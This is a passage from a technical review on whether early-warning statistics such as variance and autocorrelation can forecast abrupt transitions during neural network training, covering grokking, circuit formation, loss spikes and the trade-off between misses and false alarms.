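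Experiments with replicates avoid the problem, because researchers choose the systems before they know the outcome. A stricter indicator can also help. Boettiger and Hastings fitted the 266 records with an equation for a system approaching a fold, and none of the fits showed evidence that the system was approaching one. They caution that this method isn't immune to the bias.

### How to measure the trade-off between misses and false alarms

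Once a test includes systems that did not tip, the result depends on the alarm threshold the researcher chooses. A lower threshold catches more transitions but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of transitions caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

For example, suppose three records before a transition have τ values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three stable records have values of 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. An alarm set at 0.8 catches one transition with no false alarms. An alarm set at 0.5 catches two with one false alarm, and one set at 0.25 catches all three, still with one false alarm. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-transition record scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. This is true for seven of the nine pairs here, so the area is 0.78. Guessing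 gives 0.5, and a perfect indicator gives 1.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings drew such curves for three records. They fitted two equations to each record, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a fold, then simulated 500 new records from each equation. They tested three indicators on these simulations: the trend in variance, the trend in autocorrelation, and a model comparison that measures how much better the second equation fits than the first. The table gives the results for variance and the model comparison.

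| Original record | Data points | Caught by variance at 5% false alarms | Caught by model comparison at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance when it catches 90% | False alarms from model comparison when it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

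An alarm that sounded at random in 5% of cases would catch 5% of transitions, so variance was almost useless at that setting in the second and third records. The model comparison had an advantage because the test records came from the equations it used. Variance also had an advantage, because every unstable record was approaching a fold, where the theory predicts that variance will rise.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

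Even an indicator with a good ROC curve can give mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. For example, if an indicator catches 90% of transitions with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of 10,000 windows of data precede a transition, it would give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

- Of the 100 windows that precede a transition, 90 set off the alarm.
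- Of the other 9,900 windows, 5% set it off, which makes 495 false alarms.
- In total there are 585 alarms, and 90 of them, or about 15%, are right.

In general, if p is the share of windows that precede a transition, d the share of those that the indicator catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If 10% of windows preceded a transition, the original indicator would be right in two thirds of its alarms. Results from a test with equal numbers of stable and unstable records are therefore a poor guide to performance where transitions are rare, as they may be over a long training run. Variance had a detection rate of only 25% in the simulated population, far below that of the hypothetical indicator. At that rate, only about 5% of its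 alarms would be right in the original example.

An indicator can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If an alarm raises the probability of a transition from 1% to 15%, it may justify taking more measurements, but it would be a poor reason to close a fishery.

### Can a trained classifier do better?

In response to this record, some researchers train a classifier, often a neural network, to recognize an approaching transition. The classifier learns from many labelled time series, then assigns a probability to each label for a new one. The classifier in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), for example, chooses among five types of bifurcation and no transition. Real transitions are scarce, so most of the training data come from simulations.

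Ma and colleagues instead took real records of past transitions in the same system and generated thousands of artificial variants with similar statistical properties. They labelled the first half of each stretch between two transitions "neutral" and the second half "pre-transition", and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They then tested the classifiers on later transitions: losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of ice ages, and collapses in building activity among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest.

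Variance rose before nine of these 12 transitions and autocorrelation before seven. The classifier's estimated probability of a transition rose before all 12. Ma and colleagues also compared ROC curves on six data sets. The classifier outperformed both indicators on four, matched autocorrelation on the chick hearts, and did worse than autocorrelation on one of the sediment cores.

This is a clear gain, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The neutral records came from systems that did eventually tip, so the comparison shows whether a classifier can distinguish records near a transition from records far from one, but not how often it would raise false alarms in systems that never tip. The method also needs good records of earlier transitions in the same system, so it can't be used for the first transition of its kind.

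Classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called EWSNet on their lakes, and it was correct about 41% of the time. The kind of error depended on whether its training data had been rescaled. On monthly data, the version trained on unscaled data correctly classified 92% of the records that led to a transition but only 20% of those that did not. For the version trained on scaled data, the figures were 12% and 77%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unscaled version could be worth using where a missed transition does more harm than an unnecessary intervention. However, it raised false alarms on 80% of the records without a transition, so if 1% of windows preceded a transition, only 1.1% of its alarms would be right, and a lake manager would learn almost nothing from one. EWSNet's developers recommend further training on data that resemble the target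 system, a step O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review of such methods, similarly concludes that classifiers can give earlier warning than critical slowing down but remain prone to false alarms outside their training data. It recommends training them on a representative set of cases without a transition.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues forecast tipping points without data from past transitions. They train a network to predict how a system behaves before it tips, then run its predictions far into the future. Beyond the tipping point, the training data no longer describe the system, and the network's predictions start to violate known physical laws. The method forecasts the tipping point at the time when the violation first exceeds a set threshold. In the cloud model, where variance and autocorrelation had performed so badly, it forecast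 the collapse nearly two and a half years ahead with an error of 10 days.

The researchers set the threshold using 100 simulated runs, so they could choose the false-alarm rate in advance. They also tested the method on a simulated wing that tilted and returned without stalling. At the strictest setting, two of the three networks they tried correctly forecast that there would be no tipping point. At looser settings, a false alarm is hard to avoid in a long enough record.

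## Does a network in training meet the conditions of the theory?

The theory of critical slowing down assumes a system that rests at a stable state while its conditions slowly change and random kicks of constant strength disturb it. These assumptions are hard to meet even in ecology. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) describes the need for a long record under slowly drifting conditions as demanding in practice. A network in training violates all three assumptions to some extent, and in some models of sudden learning the network has no stable state to lose.

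### The noise in training changes for many reasons

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, starts from a standard approximation of training with small steps:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2εΣ(θ)) dW

Here θ is the set of all the weights and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Σ(θ) describes the size and direction of the minibatch noise, and ε scales it. Like the equation for the fish population, this one combines a pull, here from the gradient, with random noise. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, changes the details but keeps both parts.

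Suppose the weights have settled near a minimum of the loss. In a direction where the loss surface has curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. If a minibatch contains B examples, and the gradient has variance g² from one example to another, then approximately

autocorrelation = 1 − ηh, and variance = ηg²/(2Bh)

Curvature therefore acts as the recovery rate. If it falls towards zero, both indicators rise, as the theory predicts. But the learning rate and batch size also appear in these formulas, and developers often change them during a run. A typical schedule raises the learning rate at the start and lowers it later.

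| Learning rate η | Curvature h | Autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

In the second row, the developer has cut the learning rate and nothing else has changed. Autocorrelation is as high as in the third row, where the loss surface has flattened. In the fourth row both have happened, and variance is back to its original value, so variance does not reveal the slowing. Doubling the batch size halves the variance but does not change autocorrelation. A fair test would compute the indicators only over stretches of training with constant settings, or correct for the schedule.

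The noise also depends on the weights. Minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it shrinks where those gradients shrink. Dong found that the power of minibatch noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had formed a circuit and networks still on the plateau. The power of the noise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, differed by a factor of 72. Changes this large could hide a modest rise in variance from slower recovery.

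Dong also tested whether any ordinary training setting behaves like a temperature. In a system at thermal equilibrium, the surroundings supply both the random kicks and the friction, so the size of the fluctuations indicates how strongly the system is pulled back (the fluctuation–dissipation relation). To pass, noise had to be equally strong in all directions and independent of the network's current state. All six candidates failed, including minibatch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero).

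The indicators could still work despite this result, because variance would rise if the loss surface flattened in one direction while the noise kept moving the weights along it.

Drift during training is a further problem. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises that a record should be approximately stationary within each window, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelation stay roughly constant, but the weights and the loss drift for most of a training run. The paper also warns that a single shock can raise variance, and a brief spike in the loss could act as such a shock.

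Whether slowing is visible also depends on which variable is recorded. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a physical system with inertia and find that slowing shows up in its position but not in its velocity. Many training algorithms use momentum, which acts like inertia by carrying part of each step over into the next. By analogy, slowing might show up in the weights but not in the steps between them.

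### A long plateau without a stable state

The smallest example of a sudden drop in loss needs only two weights, u and v. The network's output is their product, and training should bring it to a target s:

L = ½(s − uv)²

With very small steps and no noise, gradient descent follows

du/dt = (s − uv)v, and dv/dt = (s − uv)u

If u and v start out equal and close to zero, the product uv is negligible at first, so du/dt is approximately su. The weights grow exponentially:

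u(t) ≈ u(0)·exp(st)

The table shows the exact solution for s = 1 and starting weights of 0.001.

| Time | u | uv | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.370 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

The loss hardly changes until time 4 and is almost zero by time 8. The point u = v = 0 is a saddle, where the loss surface curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. It was therefore unstable from the start, although on a graph the plateau looks like a stable state that suddenly gives way. The plateau is long because the weights started so small. Starting them ten times smaller would lengthen it by about 2.3 units of time.

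One direction does have a restoring force, which shrinks any difference between u and v at the rate s − uv. This rate stays close to s throughout the plateau and falls only when the loss does. It equals √(2L), so measuring it would give no information beyond the loss curve.

Noise could trigger a warning here, even though it would not create critical slowing down. Near the saddle, random displacements along the unstable direction grow instead of dying away, so both variance and autocorrelation could rise in a sliding window. That rise would come from the growth of the weights, not a loss of stability, and careful detrending might remove it. The weights themselves are a better indicator. By time 4, u has grown 55-fold while the loss has fallen by 0.6%, and the steady exponential growth of u would be easy to extrapolate. In a real network, however, it is hard to know which of millions of weights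 to watch.

Adding weight decay to the example can produce the situation the theory describes. With weight decay of strength k, the early growth becomes du/dt ≈ (s − k)u. If k is larger than s, zero is a stable state with recovery rate k − s. Slowly reducing k towards s would then bring the recovery rate towards zero, and the standard indicators could work. But a run with constant weight decay below s is already past the threshold, k = s, at its first step.

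*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses the same product in a model that groks. Each input contains one weak feature that always matches the correct label and hundreds that are pure noise. The model multiplies the useful feature by uv and gives each noise feature an ordinary weight. The noise weights adjust quickly and can fit most of the training labels. Because the useful feature is weak, uv grows slowly, and test accuracy improves only once uv is large enough.

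In this model, the noise weights come close to meeting the theory's conditions. They settle near a stable state, and the slow growth of uv moves that state. But their recovery rates depend only on the training data and the weight decay, so these rates stay constant as the useful feature emerges. Recovery is very slow when there are almost as many noise features as training examples, as in an experiment with 395 features and 400 examples. Even then, it does not get slower as generalisation approaches.

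A model can also have a formal phase transition without any slowing. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) considers two classes of points on a line with a gap between them. The classifier is a single boundary that moves towards its final position. Training error reaches zero once the boundary has passed the last misclassified training point, but test error reaches zero only when the boundary enters the gap. Suppose the boundary moves from 1 towards 0 at a relaxation rate of 1, and the gap begins at 0.1. Test error falls from 30% to 12% at time 1 and 1.7% at time 2, then reaches exactly zero at time 2.3. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order phase transition because the error reaches zero continuously but its slope changes abruptly there. The relaxation rate is the same before and after the transition.

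### A model with genuine critical slowing down

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) derives critical slowing down in a model of grokking. A linear classifier has to separate two clouds of points. The clouds lie slightly apart along one axis, which is all the classifier needs, but they are noisy in d other dimensions. With N training points, the outcome depends on the ratio d/N. Above one half, the noisy dimensions alone are almost always enough to sort the training points correctly, and the classifier overfits permanently. Below one half, the noisy dimensions are not enough, and the classifier eventually generalises perfectly.

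At a ratio of one half, the two solutions exchange stability. Just below that ratio, the overfitting solution is only slightly unstable, so training can stay near it for a very long time. The loss surface has nearly flat directions there, and the weights must move far along them. In a simplified version with two data points, the weight on the noisy direction ends at about 1.3 for a ratio of 0.4, 3.8 for 0.49 and 6.2 for 0.499. As the ratio approaches one half from below, the delay before generalisation can grow without limit, provided the noise is also large compared with the distance between the clouds.

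This is the strongest theoretical support for looking for critical slowing down in grokking, but it does not imply a rising trend during a run. The developer chooses the ratio d/N before training starts, so each run stays at a fixed distance from the critical point. Runs with ratios closer to one half would take longer to generalise. The analysis also assumes training without noise. With noise, the flat directions should produce large, slow fluctuations for much of the plateau. These would be a sign that a critical point is near, but not of when the network will generalise.

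Beck and colleagues conjecture that other cases of grokking also occur near critical points. They cite several models in which this is true but say they cannot prove it in general.

### Rival accounts of the jump

At a first-order transition, two states can coexist, as ice and liquid water do at the melting point, and a small change in conditions tips the balance between them. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies this idea to small networks trained with added noise for long enough to reach equilibrium. Before the transition, the weights of every neuron fluctuate around a state that does not capture the feature to be learned. At the transition, some neurons switch to a state that does capture it, while the rest stay as they were.

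In this account, a transition can happen once another state becomes as favourable as the original, even if the original is still stable. Fluctuations in useful directions can grow beforehand, but not necessarily without limit. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking for outliers among the neurons as a sign that a network is close to grokking. However, their theory describes how the end state of training changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network, so it cannot predict the training step at which the jump will occur.

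A state is metastable if noise can eventually push the system out of it. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested this with a 170-weight network that had two features to learn. They first trained it with weight decay so strong that it kept only one feature, then reduced the weight decay. The network stayed in the one-feature state for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly.

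Escape times followed the law that chemists use for reactions with an energy barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time rose linearly with batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit). This supports escape over a barrier, although the experiment varied only the learning rate. It also conflicts with Dong's conclusion that learning rate only sets the pace of training and never acts as a temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner fitted a barrier about 50 times higher than the one they calculated along the easiest route, and they attribute the gap to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

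A more serious obstacle to applying this to ordinary training is that networks that started from random weights were never trapped, so they learned both features in about 10 epochs. The experiment shows that escaping a trap can produce a delay like the one seen in grokking, but it does not show that ordinary runs begin in a trap.

A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize can become a glass, whose molecules keep rearranging ever more slowly. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Zhang and colleagues looked for the barrier that a first-order transition would require, found none, and proposed instead that training involves a similar slow relaxation. If training does behave like a glass, autocorrelation could rise for a long time just because the network is ageing, which would be another source of false alarms.

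**Nucleation.** Water cooled below its freezing point can stay liquid until an ice crystal large enough to grow forms by chance. Smaller crystals melt. Dong argues that a circuit similarly cannot form until its last missing parts align at the same moment. If each part has a 10% chance of aligning per attempt, and the chances are independent, three missing parts align together once in 1,000 attempts on average. Aligning only two of the three brings no reward, so training does not favour it.

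Dong tested this with a task in which a network reports whether the number of 1s among several bits is odd or even. A partial solution does no better than guessing, because both answers remain equally likely until every bit is known. Adding one part made the circuit take at least 11 times as long to form. Another experiment showed that the wait depended much more on the number of missing parts than on the total. When Dong pre-built all but three parts, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one.

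The evidence from language models comes from experiments that removed attention heads from three sizes of Pythia. Dong examined 32 cases in which an ability depended on at least two necessary heads. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability. If each head had contributed a separate share, 50% to 83% would have remained. Removing a random head outside the circuit left the ability intact.

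This result is weaker than it looks because Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it destroyed the ability, which made a large loss likely. The test also covers only how a finished circuit works, which may differ from how it formed. A circuit that needs all its parts could still have gained them one at a time. Dong accepts that parts with a use of their own, such as the previous-token head, form earlier, and applies the theory only to the final step. The account also assumes, without proof, that training explores the possibilities around the plateau thoroughly enough for the mathematics of rare escapes to apply.

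If the final step depends on a rare coincidence, the wait should be memoryless, meaning a run that has waited 10,000 steps is no closer to success than one that has just begun. Across 60 runs per setting, Dong found waiting times close to this pattern when the barrier was high, but nearly identical across runs when it was low. Dong also reports using a part that forms earlier to estimate when a circuit arrives, which is hard to reconcile with a completely memoryless wait.

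### What happens when the data mix changes

Whether a circuit forms also depends on the training data. Dong tested this in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by varying the share of repeated text, which teaches induction. None of the 12 runs with a share of 26% or less formed the induction circuit, but four of the five runs at 28% did. Dong proves that, in a simplified model, such a threshold is a fold bifurcation.

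The fold would not give early warning through critical slowing down, because the state without the circuit remains stable on both sides of it. In Dong's equations, the pull back towards that state is proportional to the share of other data. Raising the relevant share from 20% to 30% weakens the pull by only an eighth, whereas critical slowing down requires it to fall to zero. Above the threshold, a circuit can survive once noise has created it.

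The state with the circuit disappears at the fold. If the share of relevant data slowly falls, an existing circuit should become less stable and then dissolve. Dong saw such losses in small networks. All eight circuits survived when the relevant share dropped to 2%, but only five survived at 0.5%, two at 0.1% and none at zero. Likewise, in Ersoy and Wiesner's model, a learned feature disappears through a fold as weight decay increases, but the state without that feature never loses its stability. In both models, variance and autocorrelation should therefore give better warning that a network is about to lose an ability than that it is about to gain one.

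A different sign may appear near the threshold. At a share of 0.5%, some of Dong's runs formed the circuit within 7,000 steps and others took more than 80,000. In one run, the circuit formed and then dissolved. This resembles flickering between two stable states.

The accounts make different predictions for a single run with constant settings:

| Account | Variance and autocorrelation before the jump |
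|---|---|
| Departure from a saddle | No slowing, but both can rise in a sliding window as the weights grow |
| Nearby critical point, fixed data ratio | Both high in the flat directions, with no necessary upward trend |
| First-order transition | Limited changes at most; some neurons become outliers |
| Escape from a metastable state | No steady trend, but possibly a brief rise during the escape itself |
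| Glass-like relaxation | Autocorrelation may rise without any threshold ahead; variance uncertain |
| Nucleation | No steady trend; possibly flickering near the minimum data share |

These predictions are inferred from the mechanisms, not measured. They also overlap, so we could not tell from a flat record which account is right. If both indicators rose, we would need to check the recovery rate, for example by nudging the weights slightly and timing their return, similar to what Marconi and colleagues did with a laser.

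### A true transition or a steep curve?

An apparently abrupt change in one network could be a true phase transition or a steep but smooth change, which physicists call a crossover. Physicists distinguish the two by varying the size of the system. As the system grows, a true transition keeps getting sharper and its peak fluctuations keep growing, while in a crossover both level off.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the size of the system and varied the fraction of all sums that the network saw in training. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each combination of p and training fraction. At the end of training, they measured how strongly each network's internal activity was concentrated in its five main directions, because grokking replaces scattered activity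 with a few regular patterns.

To look for a common threshold, they computed a version of the Binder cumulant, which describes the shape of the distribution of a measurement m across seeds:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over the 50 networks. At a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in a first experiment with 13 primes, and near 0.42 in a second with six primes, some of them larger. A curve that keeps growing also fitted the peak in variance better than one that levels off. The difference in AIC, a score for comparing model fits, was 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second, which correspond to relative likelihoods of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1.

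This is good evidence against the smooth curve that Bi and colleagues tested, but other smooth curves might fit better. It does not show which kind of transition occurs. For the largest primes, U became negative, as it can in a first-order transition, but the networks did not split into the two distinct groups that such a transition should produce.

The result is also less useful for early warning than the growing variance suggests. Bi and colleagues measured variance between finished networks at different training fractions. The experiment doesn't show that variance rises over time within one run. A developer would need dozens of runs to measure the variance between networks, and by then some would already have grokked.

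Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, adds a time dimension. Wang took the gradient at successive points in training and marked its largest 10% of entries as active. In a simulation modelled on earthquakes, each active entry passed part of its value to its neighbours in an artificial network, which could activate them in turn. Wang then compared models of different sizes to see how the largest cascade, s, grew with the number of weights, N:

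s ∝ N^D

Random, unrelated gradients give D = 1. In modular addition, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards, while in networks that never grokked it stayed above 1. D began to diverge between the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy jumped. However, the networks that grokked came from six chosen widths and those that never grokked came from all available widths, so width may explain part of the difference.

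The direction of the change also depends on the task. For XOR, a logic problem with only four possible inputs, D rose through 1 instead of falling, so an alarm would have to be set in advance for the right direction. The crossing at 1 was also visible only after Wang aligned the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked. A monitor running during training could not use this alignment to give early warning, because the network would not yet have grokked.

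## What have simple training logs predicted?

Most training programs record a few numbers at every step. Besides the loss, these often include the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's size in the same way. Such logs take up very little storage. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal?*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained a small image classifier for 10,000 steps. A log of one number per step took up 39 kilobytes, while a copy of every weight at every step took up 559 megabytes. For a model with a billion weights, the log would be no larger, but the copies would fill about 40 terabytes.

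Researchers have used simple training logs to predict whether a network will grok and to warn of imminent loss spikes. No published study appears to have directly tested whether variance and autocorrelation rise before a circuit forms, so the evidence is indirect.

### Oscillations early in the loss curve

Grokking happens only with certain training settings, and it can take thousands of steps to find out whether a run will grok. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict this from the first 400 steps. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and on composing permutations, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One network memorised its training data before step 300 but did not fully generalise until about step 7,000.

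For each combination, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues filtered the slow decline out of the training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is equivalent to their variance if they average zero. They compared a single early value across runs, whereas the standard procedure looks for a rise in variance within one run.

They drew heat maps of this energy and of accuracy on held-out data after 10,000 steps, and noted that the two looked similar. If the pattern is reliable, 400 steps of training could be enough to predict accuracy at step 10,000. But they did not set an alarm threshold, test it on new runs or count false alarms. The runs also had different settings, which a developer already knows, and those settings alone might predict the outcome just as well. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed would be a fairer test.

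The negative runs are uncertain too because, as the team acknowledged, a network that has not generalised by step 10,000 might still do so later. To limit training time, they estimated how many steps generalisation takes with good settings and stopped runs that had still not generalised 1,000 steps past that estimate.

These oscillations do not come from minibatch noise, because the network saw its whole training set at every step. A likelier cause is that the steps were too large for the curvature of the loss surface. By the formula in the previous section, each step multiplies the displacement from a minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature. If ηh is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. (Adam rescales its steps, so its exact limit differs.)

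Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also saw long periods with almost no gradient that ended in spikes in the loss. Thilak and colleagues had earlier named this pattern the slingshot effect and reported that grokking happened almost only when slingshots began. But when Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues limited the size of the gradient, the spikes shrank and the networks still generalised, though more slowly, so large spikes do not seem essential to grokking.

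### Can a log warn of a loss spike?

The most careful test of simple logs concerns these spikes. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for 8,000 steps each, in four configurations that differed in learning rate, optimiser setting or amount of training data. In each configuration, they chose their alarm rules using four runs and tested them on four others.

They counted a spike when the loss rose at least tenfold above its recent level, or by more if it had already been fluctuating widely. A warning was correct if it came in the 500 steps before a spike. Every 50 steps, two main rules examined the last 500 values of the logarithm of the loss:

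- **Roughness** is the standard deviation of the changes from one step to the next, divided by the standard deviation of the values themselves. A jagged curve has high roughness and a smooth one has low roughness.
- **MG**, named after MacKay and Ghahramani, estimates a dimension. It treats every 20 consecutive values as the coordinates of a point, then measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a curve, and four times as many if they lie on a surface. Regular motion gives a low estimate: a signal made of four tones that repeat together scored 1.11, while one made of four unrelated tones scored 3.92.

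Karlov and Kravatskiy set the thresholds so that each rule gave at most two false alarms per 10,000 evaluated steps on the first set of runs. They applied the same thresholds to the new runs, which contained 23 spikes. Roughness gave advance warning of all 23, and MG gave advance warning of 22. Each gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps, slightly above the limit.

The published rates imply about 94,000 evaluated steps and 23 false alarms, so about half of the warnings were correct. This is far better than chance, since random alarms at a rate of 2.44 per 10,000 steps would precede only two or three of the 23 spikes. But spikes were common in these runs. If they had been ten times rarer and the false-alarm rate the same, only about 9% of warnings would have been correct.

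The dimension estimate had no advantage over much simpler statistics:

| Statistic | Log | Spikes caught, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value since the last check | Loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation, detrended | Weight norm | 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Standard deviation, detrended, relative to the mean | Loss | 23 | 2.76 |
| MG | Loss | 22 | 2.44 |
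| Lowest value since the last check | Gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Lowest value since the last check | Weight norm | 14 | 3.40 |

Someone who simply watched the lowest recent loss would have done as well as someone using roughness.

### Low roughness means high autocorrelation

Both main rules sound the alarm when their score is low, so the loss curve was unusually smooth before a spike. Low roughness is closely related to a standard sign of critical slowing down. Suppose that within a window the mean, the variance σ² and the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ stay constant. The variance of the difference between two successive values is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance:

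Var(Δx) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Taking the square root and dividing by σ gives

roughness = sd(Δx)/sd(x) = √(2(1 − ρ))

| Autocorrelation ρ | Roughness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

In such a window, low roughness means high autocorrelation, so the result is some evidence that autocorrelation in a training log can give advance warning of an abrupt event. It does not establish that the network was recovering more slowly, because roughness can be low for other reasons.

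One possible explanation is drift. The roughness rule does not remove trends from the loss, and a steady decline makes successive values resemble each other. For example, adding a steady fall of 1 unit over the window to uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers roughness from 1.41 to 0.46, the value that an autocorrelation of 0.89 would give. A straight-line trend can't explain the weight-norm result, because the weight-norm rule removes such trends. But Karlov and Kravatskiy do not report whether high or low autocorrelation triggered that alarm.

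The instability could also smooth the loss curve. As ηh approaches 2, each displacement nearly reverses the last, so the autocorrelation of the weights approaches −1, as it does before the period-doubling bifurcation in chick heart cells. Near a minimum, the loss depends on the square of the displacement, so it is the same on either side. If the displacements follow a normal distribution, the autocorrelation of their squares is the square of their autocorrelation. An autocorrelation of −0.95 in the weights would then produce one of 0.90 in the loss. This would be real critical slowing down, since disturbances would take longer to die away as ηh approached 2. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and the networks were trained with a version of Adam, for which the formula is only a rough guide.

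### A spike is not a new circuit

Even a perfect warning system for loss spikes would not warn of new circuits. A spike is a sharp rise in loss when training temporarily becomes unstable, whereas a useful circuit lowers the loss on at least some of the data as it forms.

The two events may sometimes be connected. Thilak and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out data often improved around spikes. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, a 2026 paper, proposes that slingshots supply the variance a network needs to reach the narrow region of the loss surface that contains the general solution. But Karlov and Kravatskiy did not test whether their 23 spikes improved accuracy. They trained these networks without weight decay, and in their separate grokking experiment, accuracy on held-out data stayed low when they trained on modular addition without weight decay. Many of the spikes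 may therefore have been unrelated to a general solution.

That grokking experiment is closer to early warning, but its results were much weaker. Karlov and Kravatskiy computed MG from the weight norm of small transformers learning either modular addition or how to combine permutations. They first checked whether MG was higher while held-out accuracy rose than in the periods just before and after. It was in two of six runs when they measured the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy, and in only one when they used 20% to 80%.

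They also looked for a brief dip in MG around the time of generalisation. The result depended on choices such as how many values make up each point, so they tried 26 combinations. With 24 of them, the dip was deeper in every run that grokked than in any control run. None of the 26 showed this separation once they subtracted a straight line from the weight norm in each window, so the apparent signal had depended on the norm's drift. Even without this problem, the dip would not have been a reliable advance warning, because the search for it extended to 2,000 steps after generalisation.

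### The weight norm and the time of grokking

The weight norm may still contain some information about timing. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks on addition modulo 113 with the same settings and different random seeds. They recorded 14 statistics of the weights and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training passes through a small number of unobserved states and infers them from the recorded numbers. All the networks started in the same state but left it by three different routes:

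| Number of runs | Fall in weight norm on leaving the first state, in standard deviations | Average epoch of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.59 | 2,950 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1,810 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 5,450 |

The fastest generalisation came with a moderate fall, and the slowest with a slightly larger one. An alarm with a single threshold could not use this pattern. Only two runs took the fastest route. The researchers fitted the model to complete runs and state that they were not forecasting. When they trained 40 ordinary image classifiers on the CIFAR-100 dataset, every run passed through the same states in the same order, so the route could not be used to predict which would finish first.

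### What a direct test would have to show

A direct test would compute detrended variance and autocorrelation from a training log before a known circuit forms, and compare them with the same statistics from runs where that circuit never forms. The closest results come from changes researchers made deliberately. In one experiment, at step 4,000, Karlov and Kravatskiy froze layers of an image classifier, removed some of its weights or cut its learning rate. They tried to detect the change from the weight norm, using thresholds set on other runs.

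| Statistic | Changes detected, out of 28 | False alarms, out of 16 comparison records |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change per step | 27 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, detrended, relative to the mean | 28 | 10 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation, detrended | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation detected every change but also gave false alarms on most of the records without one, while autocorrelation detected no changes. This is discouraging because the changes were large and had already happened. But critical slowing down is a theory about approaching a threshold, so it wouldn't be expected to describe a sudden intervention from outside. The results mainly show that the two indicators can fail in opposite ways on the same log.

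Another paper explicitly links grokking to critical slowing down without testing either indicator. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, published in 2026, fits the time remaining before grokking to the distance between a measure of the network's internal activity and a critical value:

time remaining ∝ (distance to the critical value)^1.65

The fit explains about half of the variation. By this formula, halving the distance cuts the remaining time to 32%, so the network speeds up as the distance shrinks and covers the second half in less than half the time it took to cover the first. The formula does not measure how fast the network recovers from disturbances.

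### When variance peaks during the jump

In several studies, variance or a similar statistic does change sharply, but at about the time of the transition. That makes it a nowcast.

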